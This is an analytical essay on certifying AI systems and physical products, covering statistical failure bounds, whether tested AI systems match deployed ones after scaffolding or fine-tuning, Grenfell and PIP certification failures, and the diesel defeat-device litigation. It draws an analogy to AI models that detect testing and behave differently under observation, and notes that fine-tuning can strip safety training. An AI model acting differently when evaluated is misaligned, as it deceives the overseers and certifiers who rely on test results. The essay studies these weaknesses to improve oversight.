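A clean record, like a pass rate, is weaker evidence when it is selected from several attempts. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of a clean record in one attempt, and a 40% chance of at least one clean record in ten attempts. To allow ten attempts and keep its overall confidence at 95%, a scheme should require about 1,770 clean tests per attempt instead of 1,000. Testers can also cheat without repeating the test, by choosing the pass mark after seeing the scores. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of when companies can rely on AI agents, guards against this by choosing its thresholds on one set of cases and freezing them before testing the agents on a separate set of 375.

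The calculated limit is also valid only if the marking is correct. If the language model that judges the scenarios misses half of the failures, the true limit is twice as high.

### One body sets the limit and another samples

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate based on such a limit. They complain that AI regulations require acceptable risk without putting a number on it. They divide the work into two stages.

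In the first, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability, δ, and the domain, ε, which is the range of variations under which the system must still give the right output. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit. Society accepts that some people will die at the permitted speed for the sake of getting around. Engineers can't derive δ from the system, so Levy and Perl want it settled in public and recorded before anyone runs a test.

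In the second stage, the developer estimates the failure rate by sampling. For an image classifier, a tool called RoMA makes many random variations of one image within the domain and records the network's confidence in the wrong answer it rates highest each time. If these values follow a bell curve, or can be transformed to follow one, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. A companion tool, gRoMA, repeats this for a random set of images from one category, such as "pedestrian", averages the results, and adds a margin for sampling error to get an upper limit on the failure rate. The system receives its certificate if this limit is no higher than δ.

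The sampling doesn't require access to the network's internals, so a regulator or an independent laboratory can repeat it and overturn the certificate. This improves on a bare pass mark because the certificate includes a claim about the failure rate in a stated domain, which others can check. If only the developer does the sampling, the result is a declaration rather than a certification in the ISO/IEC vocabulary.

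Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with a car's automatic emergency brake. They divide the domain into glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise, and require that

> ω₁P₁ + ω₂P₂ + ω₃P₃ ≤ δ

where each P is the failure rate under one condition and each ω is how often that condition occurs. If glare is ten times as common as a scratched lens, the brake may fail ten times as often with a scratched lens for the same share of the budget. This corrects for a test that contains the wrong mixture of conditions, provided that somebody knows the true mixture.

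The certificate has many gaps, much of which the paper acknowledges. It doesn't cover conditions outside the domain, deliberate attacks, or fairness. Random sampling can miss a narrow pocket of inputs where the system fails badly. For language models with typing errors in the prompt, the values often don't follow a bell curve, in which case the formal guarantee no longer applies. The sampling also starts from images that the network already classifies correctly, so the procedure measures only whether those answers stay correct under the variations. A braking system that misses some pedestrians in perfect visibility could therefore still be certified.

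The numbers are a bigger problem for the braking example. Levy and Perl set δ at 10⁻⁹, aviation's figure, and calculate the margin for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a sample is likely to stray from the truth. They say that a developer can work out the necessary sample size in advance but don't print it. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence, it is

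> ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

At a billion images a second, that would take 73 years. Counting failures directly would take far fewer samples, 4.6 billion without a failure. But the aviation figure is a rate per hour, while the sampling gives a rate per image. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so the rate per image would have to be even lower unless the brake can recover from a single wrong image.

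Another weakness in the comparison with aviation is that aircraft software is certified mainly through a controlled and traceable development process. Nobody tests it for long enough to demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) quotes the aviation software standard DO-178C as stating that the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures".

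Levy and Perl call the example a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate. Their scheme would be much more practical with a modest δ. An authority that could accept one failure in a thousand would need about 2.3 million samples by Hoeffding's inequality, or about 4,600 samples with no failures by direct counting. A developer could manage either number.

### Tests drawn from a defined field of use

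Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), two machine-learning researchers and a manager at the certifier TÜV Austria, had earlier made a simpler proposal in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*. They ask for a precise definition of the field of use, minimum performance requirements based on the risks, and a test on fresh random samples from that field.

Nessler and colleagues explain the definition with a knife that was "trained" on apples, broccoli and watermelons but fails on one variety of apple. Besides knowing that the knife is for cutting vegetables, a tester needs a question with a numerical answer, such as how often it fails to cut a vegetable while someone prepares a meal in a private kitchen in Europe. The answer may differ in a restaurant or in China. Since nobody can write down the probability of every possible meal, they propose that the developer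 describe how to gather a random case, clearly enough that independent experts would gather the same kind of case.

This meets the first assumption more directly than Levy and Perl's scheme does. The samples are whole cases from use instead of variations on images that the network gets right, so every kind of error counts, including overlooking a pedestrian in good light. But someone has to collect the cases and determine the right answer for each. Testers may include a higher proportion of dangerous cases than occurs in use, as long as they correct for this in the calculation.

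Nessler and colleagues also reject fixed test sets for certification, however carefully an institute has assembled them. Once a certificate depends on a particular set, information about that set will influence training, if only through what the engineers remember. Each certification therefore needs new samples, which makes every certificate expensive.

Nessler and colleagues admit that their method has trouble with chatbots. A tester can sample typical first questions and measure how often the answers are wrong. But a user who dislikes an answer can keep rephrasing the question until a different one appears, and the failure rate on random questions is weak evidence of whether that will work. A certificate could honestly cover the first answers to ordinary questions, but only while the developer leaves the system unchanged, since Nessler and colleagues hold that only a new test can measure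 the effect of any change.

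## Whether the tested item is the item in use

Nessler and colleagues' rule that any change requires a new test is hard to apply to mass-produced goods. A laboratory burns, crushes or dissolves a few samples, and the buyer gets a different item, perhaps one made years later. However good the test is, the buyer can rely on the certificate only if the items on sale match the tested ones in every respect that affects the result.

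### How type approval is meant to work

European regulators approve cars' emissions by type approval, in which a few samples stand for a whole design. The method is attractive because nobody has to repeat the work. *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), part of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, describes a British example. Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents the council departments that check building work in England and Wales, ran a Type Approval scheme for building products. One council assessed a product, someone else checked the assessment, and all the other councils were then supposed to accept the certificate without checking again.

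This is safe only if someone notices when the product changes. The certificate should describe the approved type closely enough for an inspector to tell which products it covers, and the contract usually requires the maker to report changes. Surveillance, through factory visits and fresh samples, is a further check.

Whether sampling finds a fault depends on how many units have it. If the maker has changed the recipe for every unit, testing one sample is enough, provided the certifier's test is sensitive to the change. If only one unit in fifty is bad, ten random samples will all be good about 82% of the time.

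### The fire test of Kingspan K15

The fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in June 2017. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the tower's plastic-cored cladding panels were the main reason the flames spread so fast. A sales representative of Arconic, which made the panels, had admitted in 2006 that the company was giving customers certificates for different products. Kingspan's K15 made up only about 5% of the insulation, but the Inquiry investigated it closely because its marketing had encouraged other firms to behave unethically.

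Kingspan's K15 is a board of combustible foam with foil on both faces. For buildings over 18 metres high, government guidance called for insulation of "limited combustibility", which K15 never had. The only alternative Kingspan could use under the guidance was for builders to install combustible insulation as part of a wall system that had passed BS 8414. In that test, a laboratory sets fire to a large mock-up of the complete wall. A pass covered only the combination of materials tested.

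In May 2005 Kingspan tested a wall with K15 behind cement-based boards. Nobody would have put those boards on a real building, but Kingspan wanted them to represent any cladding that doesn't burn. The wall passed. By September 2006 Kingspan was selling a new version of K15, with a different chemical to expand the foam and small holes in the foil. It made these changes to improve insulation and speed up production. The holes took up less than 0.5% of the surface, and the company's technical director didn't expect the new board to burn very differently. The foil supplier had warned in 2005 that it would, because gases could escape through the holes and burn.

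| Date of BS 8414 test | Foam in the tested wall | Result | Foam on sale at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2005 | Old version | Passed | Old version |
| December 2007 to June 2008, four tests | New version | All failed | New version |
| January 2014 | Unknown | Failed | New version |
| March 2014 | Trial version | Failed | New version |
| July 2014 | Another trial version | Passed | New version |

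A Kingspan employee described the December 2007 test fire as a "raging inferno", and the laboratory stopped the test early for fear that the building would catch fire. The failed walls had steel frames and different cladding, so Kingspan's managers could still argue that the foam was not to blame. But in April 2008 the same employee reported a small laboratory test that compared the two foams directly, in which the new foam caught fire sooner and gave off twice as much heat.

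Kingspan kept using the 2005 test to sell the new foam. In October 2008 the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a certifier of building products, issued a certificate for K15 that described the test without giving its date. Kingspan's contract required it to report changes to the product, but it didn't tell the BBA about the new foam or the four failures. The BBA hadn't visited the factory to assess K15 before issuing the certificate, apparently because other Kingspan products already had certificates.

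LABC's type approval followed in May 2009. It was written by a council officer in Herefordshire, a county with no buildings over 18 metres. He had no training in fire testing, and LABC told him he could rely on the BBA's certificate. The approval wrongly stated that K15 could be considered a material of limited combustibility and was suitable above 18 metres. Like the BBA's certificate, it cited a test of foam that was not on sale. Kingspan's technical manager then ordered an end to fire tests on K15.

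Kingspan later used the July 2014 pass to sell its standard board too, although the tested wall had contained a trial version that it never sold. Until June 2015, it had no BS 8414 classification for a wall containing the foam it was selling, and it didn't withdraw the misleading reports until October 2020. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that the company had deliberately relied on tests of a different product. Kingspan now accepts that it should have repeated the 2005 test with the new foam, but denies that its failings contributed to the fire.

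Even if the foam had never changed, the 2005 result would not have covered walls with other cladding. Kingspan had treated the result for one wall as if it applied to its insulation in any wall. But the change of foam would have been easy to detect without another full-scale fire test. A certifier who had kept a piece of the original board could have compared it with a new one in a small test and discovered in 2006 that the two burned differently.

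### PIP and the certified factory

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) left the approved design of its breast implants unchanged on paper but departed from it in the factory, filling implants with industrial silicone gel. Hielard and Taix (2018) reported for the news agency AFP that this gel was cheaper than medical-grade gel and more dangerous to the women who received it.

PIP had appointed the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system, one of the routes to market under EU law. The certifier had to audit the system, inspect the factory, and examine a file describing the implants' design. After that, it had to inspect PIP periodically to confirm that the company was following the system. The law also allowed it to visit without warning and carry out tests.

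From 1998 to 2008 TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP, all announced in advance. It never looked at PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. The French authorities discovered in 2010 that PIP was using industrial silicone. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, had them removed and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using approved silicone.

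The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the certifier's duties were. Its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) held that certifiers had no general obligation to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records, but did have "a duty to be alert". If evidence suggested that a device might not comply, the certifier had to take every step needed to find out whether the device could keep its certificate. The court also held that the certifier's work was meant to protect patients, but that national law determined when patients could claim damages.

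A certifier that never looks at the records may never come across such evidence, so it matters what the certifier should notice, and French judges disagreed about this. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence held that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed that PIP was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. The court awarded each plaintiff €3,000. In May 2023 France's supreme court, the Cour de cassation, partly overturned that ruling in *Arrêt n° 299 FS-B* (2023). But in *Arrêt n° 301 FS-B* (2023), issued the same day, it too treated the shortage of gel as a warning sign that could justify a surprise visit, because the volumes the auditors had seen were too small for PIP's output and were nil in 2004.

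Suppose an implant holds 300 grams of gel and the factory makes 10,000 implants in a year, so it needs three tonnes of gel. If the approved supplier delivered only one tonne, at least two thirds of the implants contain something else. An auditor can work this out without cutting an implant open.

Three years after the discovery at PIP, the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013 on the audits and assessments* (2013) advised certifiers to make this comparison wherever a maker might swap raw materials. It also advised them to send at least two auditors on a surprise visit at least once every three years, and to check a recently made device, preferably one taken from the production line. If the auditors needed a visa, the maker was to supply an invitation with the date left blank. The Recommendation was made under the directives of the time and created no new legal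 duties.

### What counts as the same AI system

For software, a cryptographic signature like the one on Tuan and Sanyal's Trust Certificate can show whether two files are identical, but someone has to decide which files to compare. An operator may leave a language model's *weights*, the numbers it acquires in training, unchanged but rewrite its standing instructions (the *system prompt*), connect new tools, remove a content filter or change the *scaffold*, the software that passes tasks to the model and handles its answers. *Fine-tuning*, or further training for a particular use, changes the weights themselves.

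Most safety benchmarks test the bare model, but customers use a product built around it, much as the wall is built around the insulation board.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much scaffolds change models' safety scores. It tested six leading models of February 2026 on four benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored answers. A scaffold that had the model alternate between reasoning and acting and one that used several agents each lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 percentage points. The third, "map-reduce", splits a question into parts, gives them to separate copies of the model and combines their answers. It lowered the average by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer in every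 14.

Some models' scores changed much more than the averages. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. If the bank moved its agent, which scored 0.96, to a new scaffold without changing the weights, a loss of 7.3 points would lower the score to 0.887 and move the agent from Approved to Conditional. A loss of 16.8 points would lower it to 0.792, and the gate would reject the agent.

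Some of this change comes from the measurement rather than from how safely the models behave. When map-reduce split up a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options, so the copies answered an open-ended question instead. Gringras found that switching between these formats could by itself move scores by about 5 to 20 points, partly because he had to mark them differently. He had also used Opus 4.6, one of the models he was testing, to build most of the test software, and he asks for an independent team to repeat the work. If the scaffold made the model less safe, the certificate for the bare model doesn't cover the product, but if it only affected the measurement, the score depends on details of the test that have little to do with safety.

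Fine-tuning is at least as troublesome. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) warns that it can remove a model's safety training even when the new data contains nothing harmful, and that most well-meaning developers probably don't know this. The paper also found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up made the safety results vary surprisingly. *SPQR* (2025) reports that after harmless fine-tuning, a model's output quality often held steady or improved while harmful behaviour returned. A customer who checked only the quality would think the change had gone well. Similarly, Kingspan changed its foam to make it insulate better, and the new foam performed worse in fire.

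*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that fine-tuning could raise or lower a model's measured safety, depending on the benchmark and on who or what did the grading.

Identical weights or a small change don't guarantee that a certificate still applies. For a certificate's purposes, two systems are the same if no difference between them affects the target property. With K15, holes in 0.5% of the surface mattered, but a different colour of ink on the foil presumably would not have. Fire engineers can often predict which changes will matter because they understand how foam burns. Nobody yet understands language models well enough to predict whether a new system prompt will matter.

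### A new certificate for every change

Tuan and Sanyal's rule, like that of Nessler and colleagues, treats every change as if it mattered, so nobody has to guess which changes are harmless.

Limiting a pass to the exact item tested can require more tests than people are willing to run. Under BS 8414, a pass did not cover a wall with any different component. A fire engineer at NHBC, Britain's largest private building inspector, accepted that testing every wall design that used K15 would take "a vast number of tests" and keep the laboratory busy for months. NHBC instead promoted "desktop studies", in which a consultant argued on paper from existing tests to the untested wall. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry judged that by 2015 this practice was full of dangerous shortcomings. Such a strict rule may therefore leave buyers relying on someone's opinion, which the test was meant to replace.

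An AI supplier with 20 customers, each with its own prompt and tools, would need 240 certificates a year if it updated every product monthly. It would also lose its certificate if it repaired a safety flaw, but not if it left the flaw alone. Automated tests are much cheaper than fire tests on walls, so a supplier could probably afford to rerun simulated scenarios after each update. The fresh cases from real use that Nessler and colleagues require would be harder to afford.

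### Changes agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices that use AI get some changes approved in advance. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker submits a plan with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop, test and introduce each one, and their likely effects. If the agency accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each.

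For instance, a company whose software looks for tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner. The company could commit to releasing the new version only if that version still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a set of scans kept out of training.

A plan like this depends on someone knowing in advance which changes to list and which test would reveal a bad one. That is plausible for a tumour detector, which has one job and a clear measure of success, but much less so for a general-purpose model, because a change can also make the test uninformative. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* found that a model fine-tuned to give yes-or-no answers may lose the ability to write coherent text. Its replies to the usual safety prompts then reveal little about its safety, and a plan that relied on those prompts could approve or block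 the change without good reason.

The maker also carries out the plan. Kingspan had an internal procedure for product changes, and its technical director had revised the procedure to make sure the switch to the new foam would include fire testing. The technical manager signed off the fire section in February 2008, over a year after the new board went on sale and two months after the first failed wall test. He told the Inquiry that signing off meant the work was "in hand".

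### Certifying the organisation

A certifier could instead approve the company and leave it to manage its own changes. This is the only rule of these that easily keeps up with a supplier that changes its product every week. It also focuses the certifier's attention on the people who decide whether a change needs testing.

An organisation can have excellent procedures on paper and still sell something that bypasses them. TÜV Rheinland assessed the quality system of PIP, a breast implant maker, for ten years, but the certificate gave patients no protection when PIP bought the wrong gel. The better an organisation's reputation, the less closely anyone may look. The BBA saw no need to visit before certifying Kingspan's K15 insulation because it trusted Kingspan's other products.

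The European Commission responded by keeping the audits of the organisation and adding surprise checks of the product. An AI certifier could similarly open an ordinary customer account, question the live service without notice, and compare the answers with those of the system it had tested. The comparison would be informative only if neither the supplier nor the model could distinguish the certifier from a customer.

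## Products that behave differently under test: the law of diesel emissions

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during a test and relaxed them in ordinary driving. The US Environmental Protection Agency reported in 2015 that on the road they emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as the American standard allowed. According to *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*, a Norwegian news report in Teknisk Ukeblad, the company admitted installing the software in 11 million vehicles. It has since paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, mostly in the United States.

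A certifier who compared the tested car with the customer's car would have found the same engine and the same software in both. The laboratory could also have measured everything correctly. Courts have been arguing ever since about whether cars that behaved differently under test met the standard.

### A twenty-minute drive in a laboratory

Cockerill (2026), the English judge who decided the largest of the diesel cases, describes the European test in detail in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*. A 2007 EU regulation limited emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that damage health and help form smog. A diesel car could emit up to 180 milligrams of NOx per kilometre under the Euro 5 standard and 80 under its successor, Euro 6.

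For the cars in these cases, testers measured emissions over the New European Driving Cycle. They left the car for at least six hours in a room at 20 to 30°C, put it on rollers and drove it 11 kilometres through a fixed sequence of speeds lasting 1,180 seconds. The sequence repeated a gentle urban drive four times, then simulated a flat, straight road with a brief burst at 120 km/h. The result was an average over the whole trip, so a car could exceed the limit for part of the way and still pass.

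Nobody thought the test faithfully reproduced real driving. According to the regulation's preamble, revisions might be needed to make "real world emissions correspond to those measured at type approval". Until the test was revised, carmakers knew in advance the temperature of the room and the speed at every second.

Carmakers also had reasons to run the emission controls less on the road. Exhaust gas recirculation, a common method, feeds some of the exhaust back into the cylinders to lower the burning temperature, which reduces NOx but tends to increase soot and fuel consumption. Another method injects a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust, and the more NOx it removes, the sooner the AdBlue tank needs refilling. Drivers can't see NOx, but they notice when the engine is sluggish or the tank is empty.

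### How the software recognised the test

Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the problem by measuring emissions on the road. Investigators later established that the Volkswagen engine had two modes. In Mode 1 it recirculated enough exhaust to pass the test, while in Mode 2 it recirculated less and would have failed. The software checked whether the car was following the predictable path of the test cycle. An ordinary driver might start in Mode 1, but within a few seconds would usually accelerate in a way that didn't fit the cycle, and the car would switch to Mode 2.

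In *How They Did It*, a 2017 paper for an IEEE security conference, Moritz Contag and colleagues examined how the code recognised a test. They analysed the firmware, the software built into the engine's control computer, without needing to drive the cars. Volkswagen's code compared the distance travelled with the time since the engine had started. As long as the distance stayed between an upper and a lower curve drawn around a known test cycle, the code treated the drive as a test. It could hold up to ten such profiles, under the innocuous name "acoustic condition".

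Contag and colleagues then automated the search, checked about 900 firmware images covering eight years, and found a potential defeat device in more than 400. They also found a cruder device in the Fiat 500X, which ran the emission controls normally for the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, a little longer than many official tests.

The study counted firmware images rather than cars, and the word "potential" matters because a function can be present in the code without being switched on. But the study shows why more of the same testing would not have helped. A Volkswagen would have passed however many times a laboratory repeated the cycle, because its software detected the test. European rules also required cars to be able to pass the same test later in their lives, and Volkswagen's could do so because they still carried the detector.

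### Does a car that passes the test comply?

If the law had contained only the emissions limits, Volkswagen would have had a strong case. The limits applied to the result of the laboratory cycle, and its cars met them there. But the 2007 regulation also banned "defeat devices". Its definition covers any element of a car's design that

- senses temperature, speed or any other parameter,
- for the purpose of changing how any part of the emission control system operates, and
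- reduces the effectiveness of that system in conditions that can reasonably be expected in normal use.

The ban has three exceptions. The first is for devices needed to protect the engine from damage or accident and for safe operation. The second is for starting the engine, and the third is for conditions that the test substantially includes.

In *Crossley v Volkswagen* in 2020, the High Court in London applied this definition to Volkswagen's two modes and held that the software was a defeat device. The judge, Mr Justice Waksman, compared the car's emissions on the road with its emissions in the test, rather than with what they would have been on the road without the software, as Volkswagen had argued. He reasoned that the law used the test to represent real driving, so the controls had become less effective if they did less on the road than in the test. Volkswagen also argued that the court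 should look at all pollutants together, since a rise in NOx might come with a fall in something else. Waksman rejected this because too much of any one pollutant was undesirable in itself.

A second *Crossley* judgment, in 2021, dealt with the certificate of conformity that comes with each new car and states that the car belongs to an approved type. The owners argued that a defeat device automatically made this certificate invalid. Waksman called the argument "clearly unfounded". Nothing in the legislation made a certificate void just because someone later showed that the car didn't comply, and regulators had other remedies, such as recalls or withdrawing the approval. A car could therefore have a legally valid certificate and still break the rules that the certificate said it met. The parties later settled the case.

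### The European rulings

The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar result in December 2020 in *CLCV*, a French criminal case. The manufacturer was anonymous, but the facts match Volkswagen's. Some of its cars emitted up to 3.6 times the NOx recorded at approval. An expert calculated that if the cars had recirculated exhaust in traffic as they did in the test, they would have produced about half as much NOx but perhaps 5% more carbon monoxide, unburned fuel and carbon dioxide.

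The court held that a device which detects the approval procedure and improves the emission controls to pass is a defeat device, even if the same improvement sometimes occurs on the road by chance. It also read the exception for engine damage narrowly, limiting it to immediate risks of damage that create a specific hazard while driving. Recirculated exhaust gradually clogs an engine with soot, but the court said that clogging and ageing are foreseeable and normal, so they can't justify a defeat device.

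In July 2022 the court went further and ruled that a Volkswagen engine contained a defeat device even though it did not detect the test cycle itself. The engine recirculated exhaust fully only between 15 and 33°C and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. A temperature range outside which a car reduces its emission controls is called a *thermal window*. The court reasoned that Europeans often drive in colder weather and at higher altitudes. It added that no exception could cover a device that operated during most of the year, because the exception would then defeat the purpose of the rule.

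Later that year the court considered the software update that Volkswagen had used to repair its two-mode engines. The update cut exhaust recirculation to 85% of its normal rate on cold days and to nothing below −9°C. The court held that the partial cut alone made the software a defeat device. In 2023, in a case against Mercedes, it ruled that buyers of cars with illegal defeat devices must have a right to compensation, and that type approval didn't settle whether a device was legal.

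### The Pan-NOx case

Cockerill's judgment of 10 July 2026 addressed how far this reasoning extends. About 1.6 million claimants had sued most of the large carmakers in the Pan-NOx litigation. The court first tried the claims against Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, and Renault and Nissan, using 20 sample vehicles. The claimants challenged roughly 40 devices in these cars, none of them Volkswagen's. They said about seven recognised the test cycle, and argued that the rest simply made the emissions controls work well in the test and less well outside it.

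Both sides agreed that the emissions limits applied only in the laboratory cycle. The regulation also did not require a maker to do better than the test, or as well as technology allowed. As Cockerill put it, the obligation was to pass the test and to leave out prohibited defeat devices. A car could therefore emit more than the permitted 80 milligrams whenever it was on the road without breaching the limit. The two sides disagreed about how much the ban on defeat devices added to the requirement to pass the test.

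The claimants read the definition broadly. The regulation's main purpose was to clean the air, and a separate article required makers to ensure that emissions were effectively limited "under normal conditions of use". The definition ends by referring to reduced effectiveness in normal driving, and Cockerill admitted that a quick reading of it almost inevitably favours the claimants. The European court's rulings on thermal windows also supported them.

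Their most persuasive argument was that if the law banned only devices that detect the exact test, a maker could evade it by choosing a trigger slightly wider than the test conditions. An engine that runs its emission controls fully only between 17 and 33°C doesn't detect the test, but it will always be clean in a laboratory kept at 20 to 30°C.

The carmakers replied that the broad reading would reimpose the limits indirectly. On the claimants' case, a car that reduced exhaust recirculation by a fraction of a percentage point for a moment or two, and only at −10°C, would contain an illegal defeat device unless an exception applied. Practically every Euro 5 and Euro 6 diesel would contain one. Yet engineers on both sides accepted that some reductions are necessary, because an engine that takes in very cold air and too much exhaust may not burn its fuel steadily. Breaking the ban could also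 bring criminal penalties, so carmakers needed to know in advance what it covered.

They also relied on the words "senses" and "for the purpose of", which would be odd choices if the drafters had cared only about results. In the Danish, Dutch and Romanian versions of the regulation, the term for a defeat device translates as "manipulation device". Ford compared a carmaker to a job applicant, who may emphasise strengths but may not fabricate anything.

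### What the judge decided

Cockerill mostly agreed with the carmakers. In her reading, a defeat device is one that senses a parameter of the test, or of its boundary, and "objectively operates with the purpose" of making the emissions controls work better when it senses a test than in other driving. Worse performance on the road does not by itself meet this definition.

She included the boundary because of the claimants' argument about evasion, which she called strong. A device tuned to conditions just outside the test counts as cheating unless there was a good reason to start there, such as an engineer choosing that temperature to prevent misfires. She also allowed some "optimisation" for the test. A maker that knows its ordinary settings would pass may improve them to get a better score, but one that relies on special settings to pass is at risk.

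According to the High Court's summary of its judgment, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), two devices failed on this reading. One was a way of injecting fuel in some Peugeot-Citroën cars. The other kept the coolant in some Mercedes engines at a lower temperature, and Mercedes had removed it from cars with an update in December 2015. The claimants said that the cooler engine made the software cut exhaust recirculation later.

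The Mercedes device operated only when the outside air was between 15 and 35°C, among other conditions. It also had a timer. If the engine started at between 20 and 30°C, the timer ran for 1,300 to 1,600 seconds, slightly longer than the 1,180-second test. The claimants relied heavily on Mercedes' failure to explain what the timer was for. Such evidence can reveal a device's purpose without an admission from the manufacturer, and it closely resembles what Contag and colleagues had found in the Fiat.

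Cockerill also held that the claimants had not proved that the coolant device made the controls less effective. On her interpretation they didn't need to, because the device's purpose was what mattered. Oddly, this means a device can be illegal without proof in court that it increased pollution, while a car that pollutes heavily on the road can be legal if its settings have a genuine engineering reason.

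She considered what would follow if a higher court preferred the broader reading. "Normal" conditions would then mean those that drivers commonly encounter, which she put at temperatures of 3 to 30°C and altitudes up to about 600 metres. Most of the allegations would still fail, but each of the lead manufacturers would have had defeat devices in some cars.

### How strong is the narrow reading?

The judgment departs from the European court on several points. *CLCV* bound Cockerill because the European court decided it a few days before EU rulings stopped binding English courts. The 2022 rulings did not bind her, and she declined to follow them on thermal windows because hers was the first court to hear detailed expert evidence on how diesel engines work. That is a reasonable ground for a second look, since the experts' reports ran to more than 10,000 pages. She also thought that nearly all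 the devices in the European cases would fail her test. The two approaches therefore differ mainly over cars whose controls weaken in ordinary cold weather for reasons unconnected with the test.

Her use of later legislation is less convincing. The EU's next standard, Euro 7, bans "manipulation devices", and she took the new name as support for the narrow reading. But Euro 7 defines such a device by its result, as anything that makes a car break the rules when driven while appearing to comply when tested. The main part of the definition mentions neither sensing nor purpose. The preamble also calls for a broad interpretation in line with the European court's defeat-device rulings, which Cockerill had partly declined to follow.

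The practical argument for her reading is stronger. The broad reading requires a court to compare how well the controls worked on the road and in the test, and the trial produced no satisfactory way to measure this. An AdBlue system, for instance, works poorly until it has warmed up, which takes up much of a twenty-minute test, so a fair comparison with an hour on the motorway is hard to define. The claimants asked how clean the car should have been on the road, but the regulation's only numerical limit applied in the laboratory.

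Cockerill refused the claimants permission to appeal on 8 October 2026, as reported in Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026), so they have to ask the Court of Appeal directly. Their lawyers intend to do so, according to Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026). The High Court had scheduled a further trial for the same month, on compensation and other consequences of any breach. Mercedes told a London court that buyers of cars with defeat devices had suffered no loss, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*. The carmakers have asked for more than £120 million towards their legal costs, as reported in Law360's *Carmakers Seek £120M In Interim Costs After Dieselgate Win*.

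### Why ban a way of passing?

Lawmakers banned software like Volkswagen's, which detected the laboratory test, because they wanted less NOx in the air people breathe. If they had wanted only cars that pass the test, they would have had no reason to ban it, since it helped cars pass reliably and at low cost.

A maker that cheats on the test takes sales from honest ones, and this is unfair because buyers and regulators take the test result as a sign of how the car behaves elsewhere. If nobody drew that inference, a car that performed well only in the laboratory would deceive no one. So even if the ban exists to keep competition fair, as a sport's ban on certain drugs does, the reason for it still depends on what people infer from the test.

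The ban covers cars that change their behaviour because they are being tested, but it doesn't make test results a reliable guide to road emissions if the test is too easy. A car may run the same software on the rollers and on a steep hill, and still pollute far more on the hill because the engine is working harder. In 2016 the UK Department for Transport tested a range of diesel cars outside the standard laboratory cycle. It found no other maker using software like Volkswagen's. Yet the Euro 5 cars emitted an average of 1,135 milligrams of NOx per kilometre and the Euro 6 cars 500, both more than six times their laboratory limits. Manufacturers told the department that they reduced exhaust recirculation at low temperatures to avoid soot.

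Whatever the courts decide about thermal windows, these figures show that a gap of this size can arise without a car that recognises the test, when engineers design for a mild, predictable cycle and give much less weight to conditions outside it. Regulators could reduce that part of the gap only by changing the test.

### Testing on the road

The EU began testing car emissions on the road in 2016 with the Real Driving Emissions test. A tester fixes a portable measuring device to the exhaust and drives the car in traffic for 90 to 120 minutes. The trip must be roughly one third urban, one third rural and one third motorway, with at least 16 kilometres of each. It has no fixed sequence of speeds, so a car can't detect the test by matching its progress against a stored curve. At first regulators only monitored the results. From September 2017, makers had to carry out the test to get a new type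 of car approved.

Lawmakers also set a limit for the road, through a multiplier called a *conformity factor*. The car's road emissions may be no higher than the laboratory limit times this factor. For a Euro 6 diesel, the successive EU regulations allow:

| New types approved from | Conformity factor for NOx | NOx allowed on the road (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 |
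| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 |

Part of the allowance covers the lower precision of portable equipment. The rest of the original allowance gave makers time to redesign their engines. Although the original factor let a car emit more than twice the laboratory limit, it was stricter than the previous rule, which set no limit on the road. The average Euro 6 car in the British tests would have failed it, with emissions about three times what it allowed.

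The measured gap shrank under the new rules. The German motoring club ADAC reported in 2019 that diesels approved under them emitted on average about three quarters less NOx in its tests than earlier Euro 6 cars. The same reduction would cut the British average from 500 milligrams to about 125, or from six times the laboratory limit to roughly one and a half times. The comparison is rough because the two organisations tested different cars in different ways.

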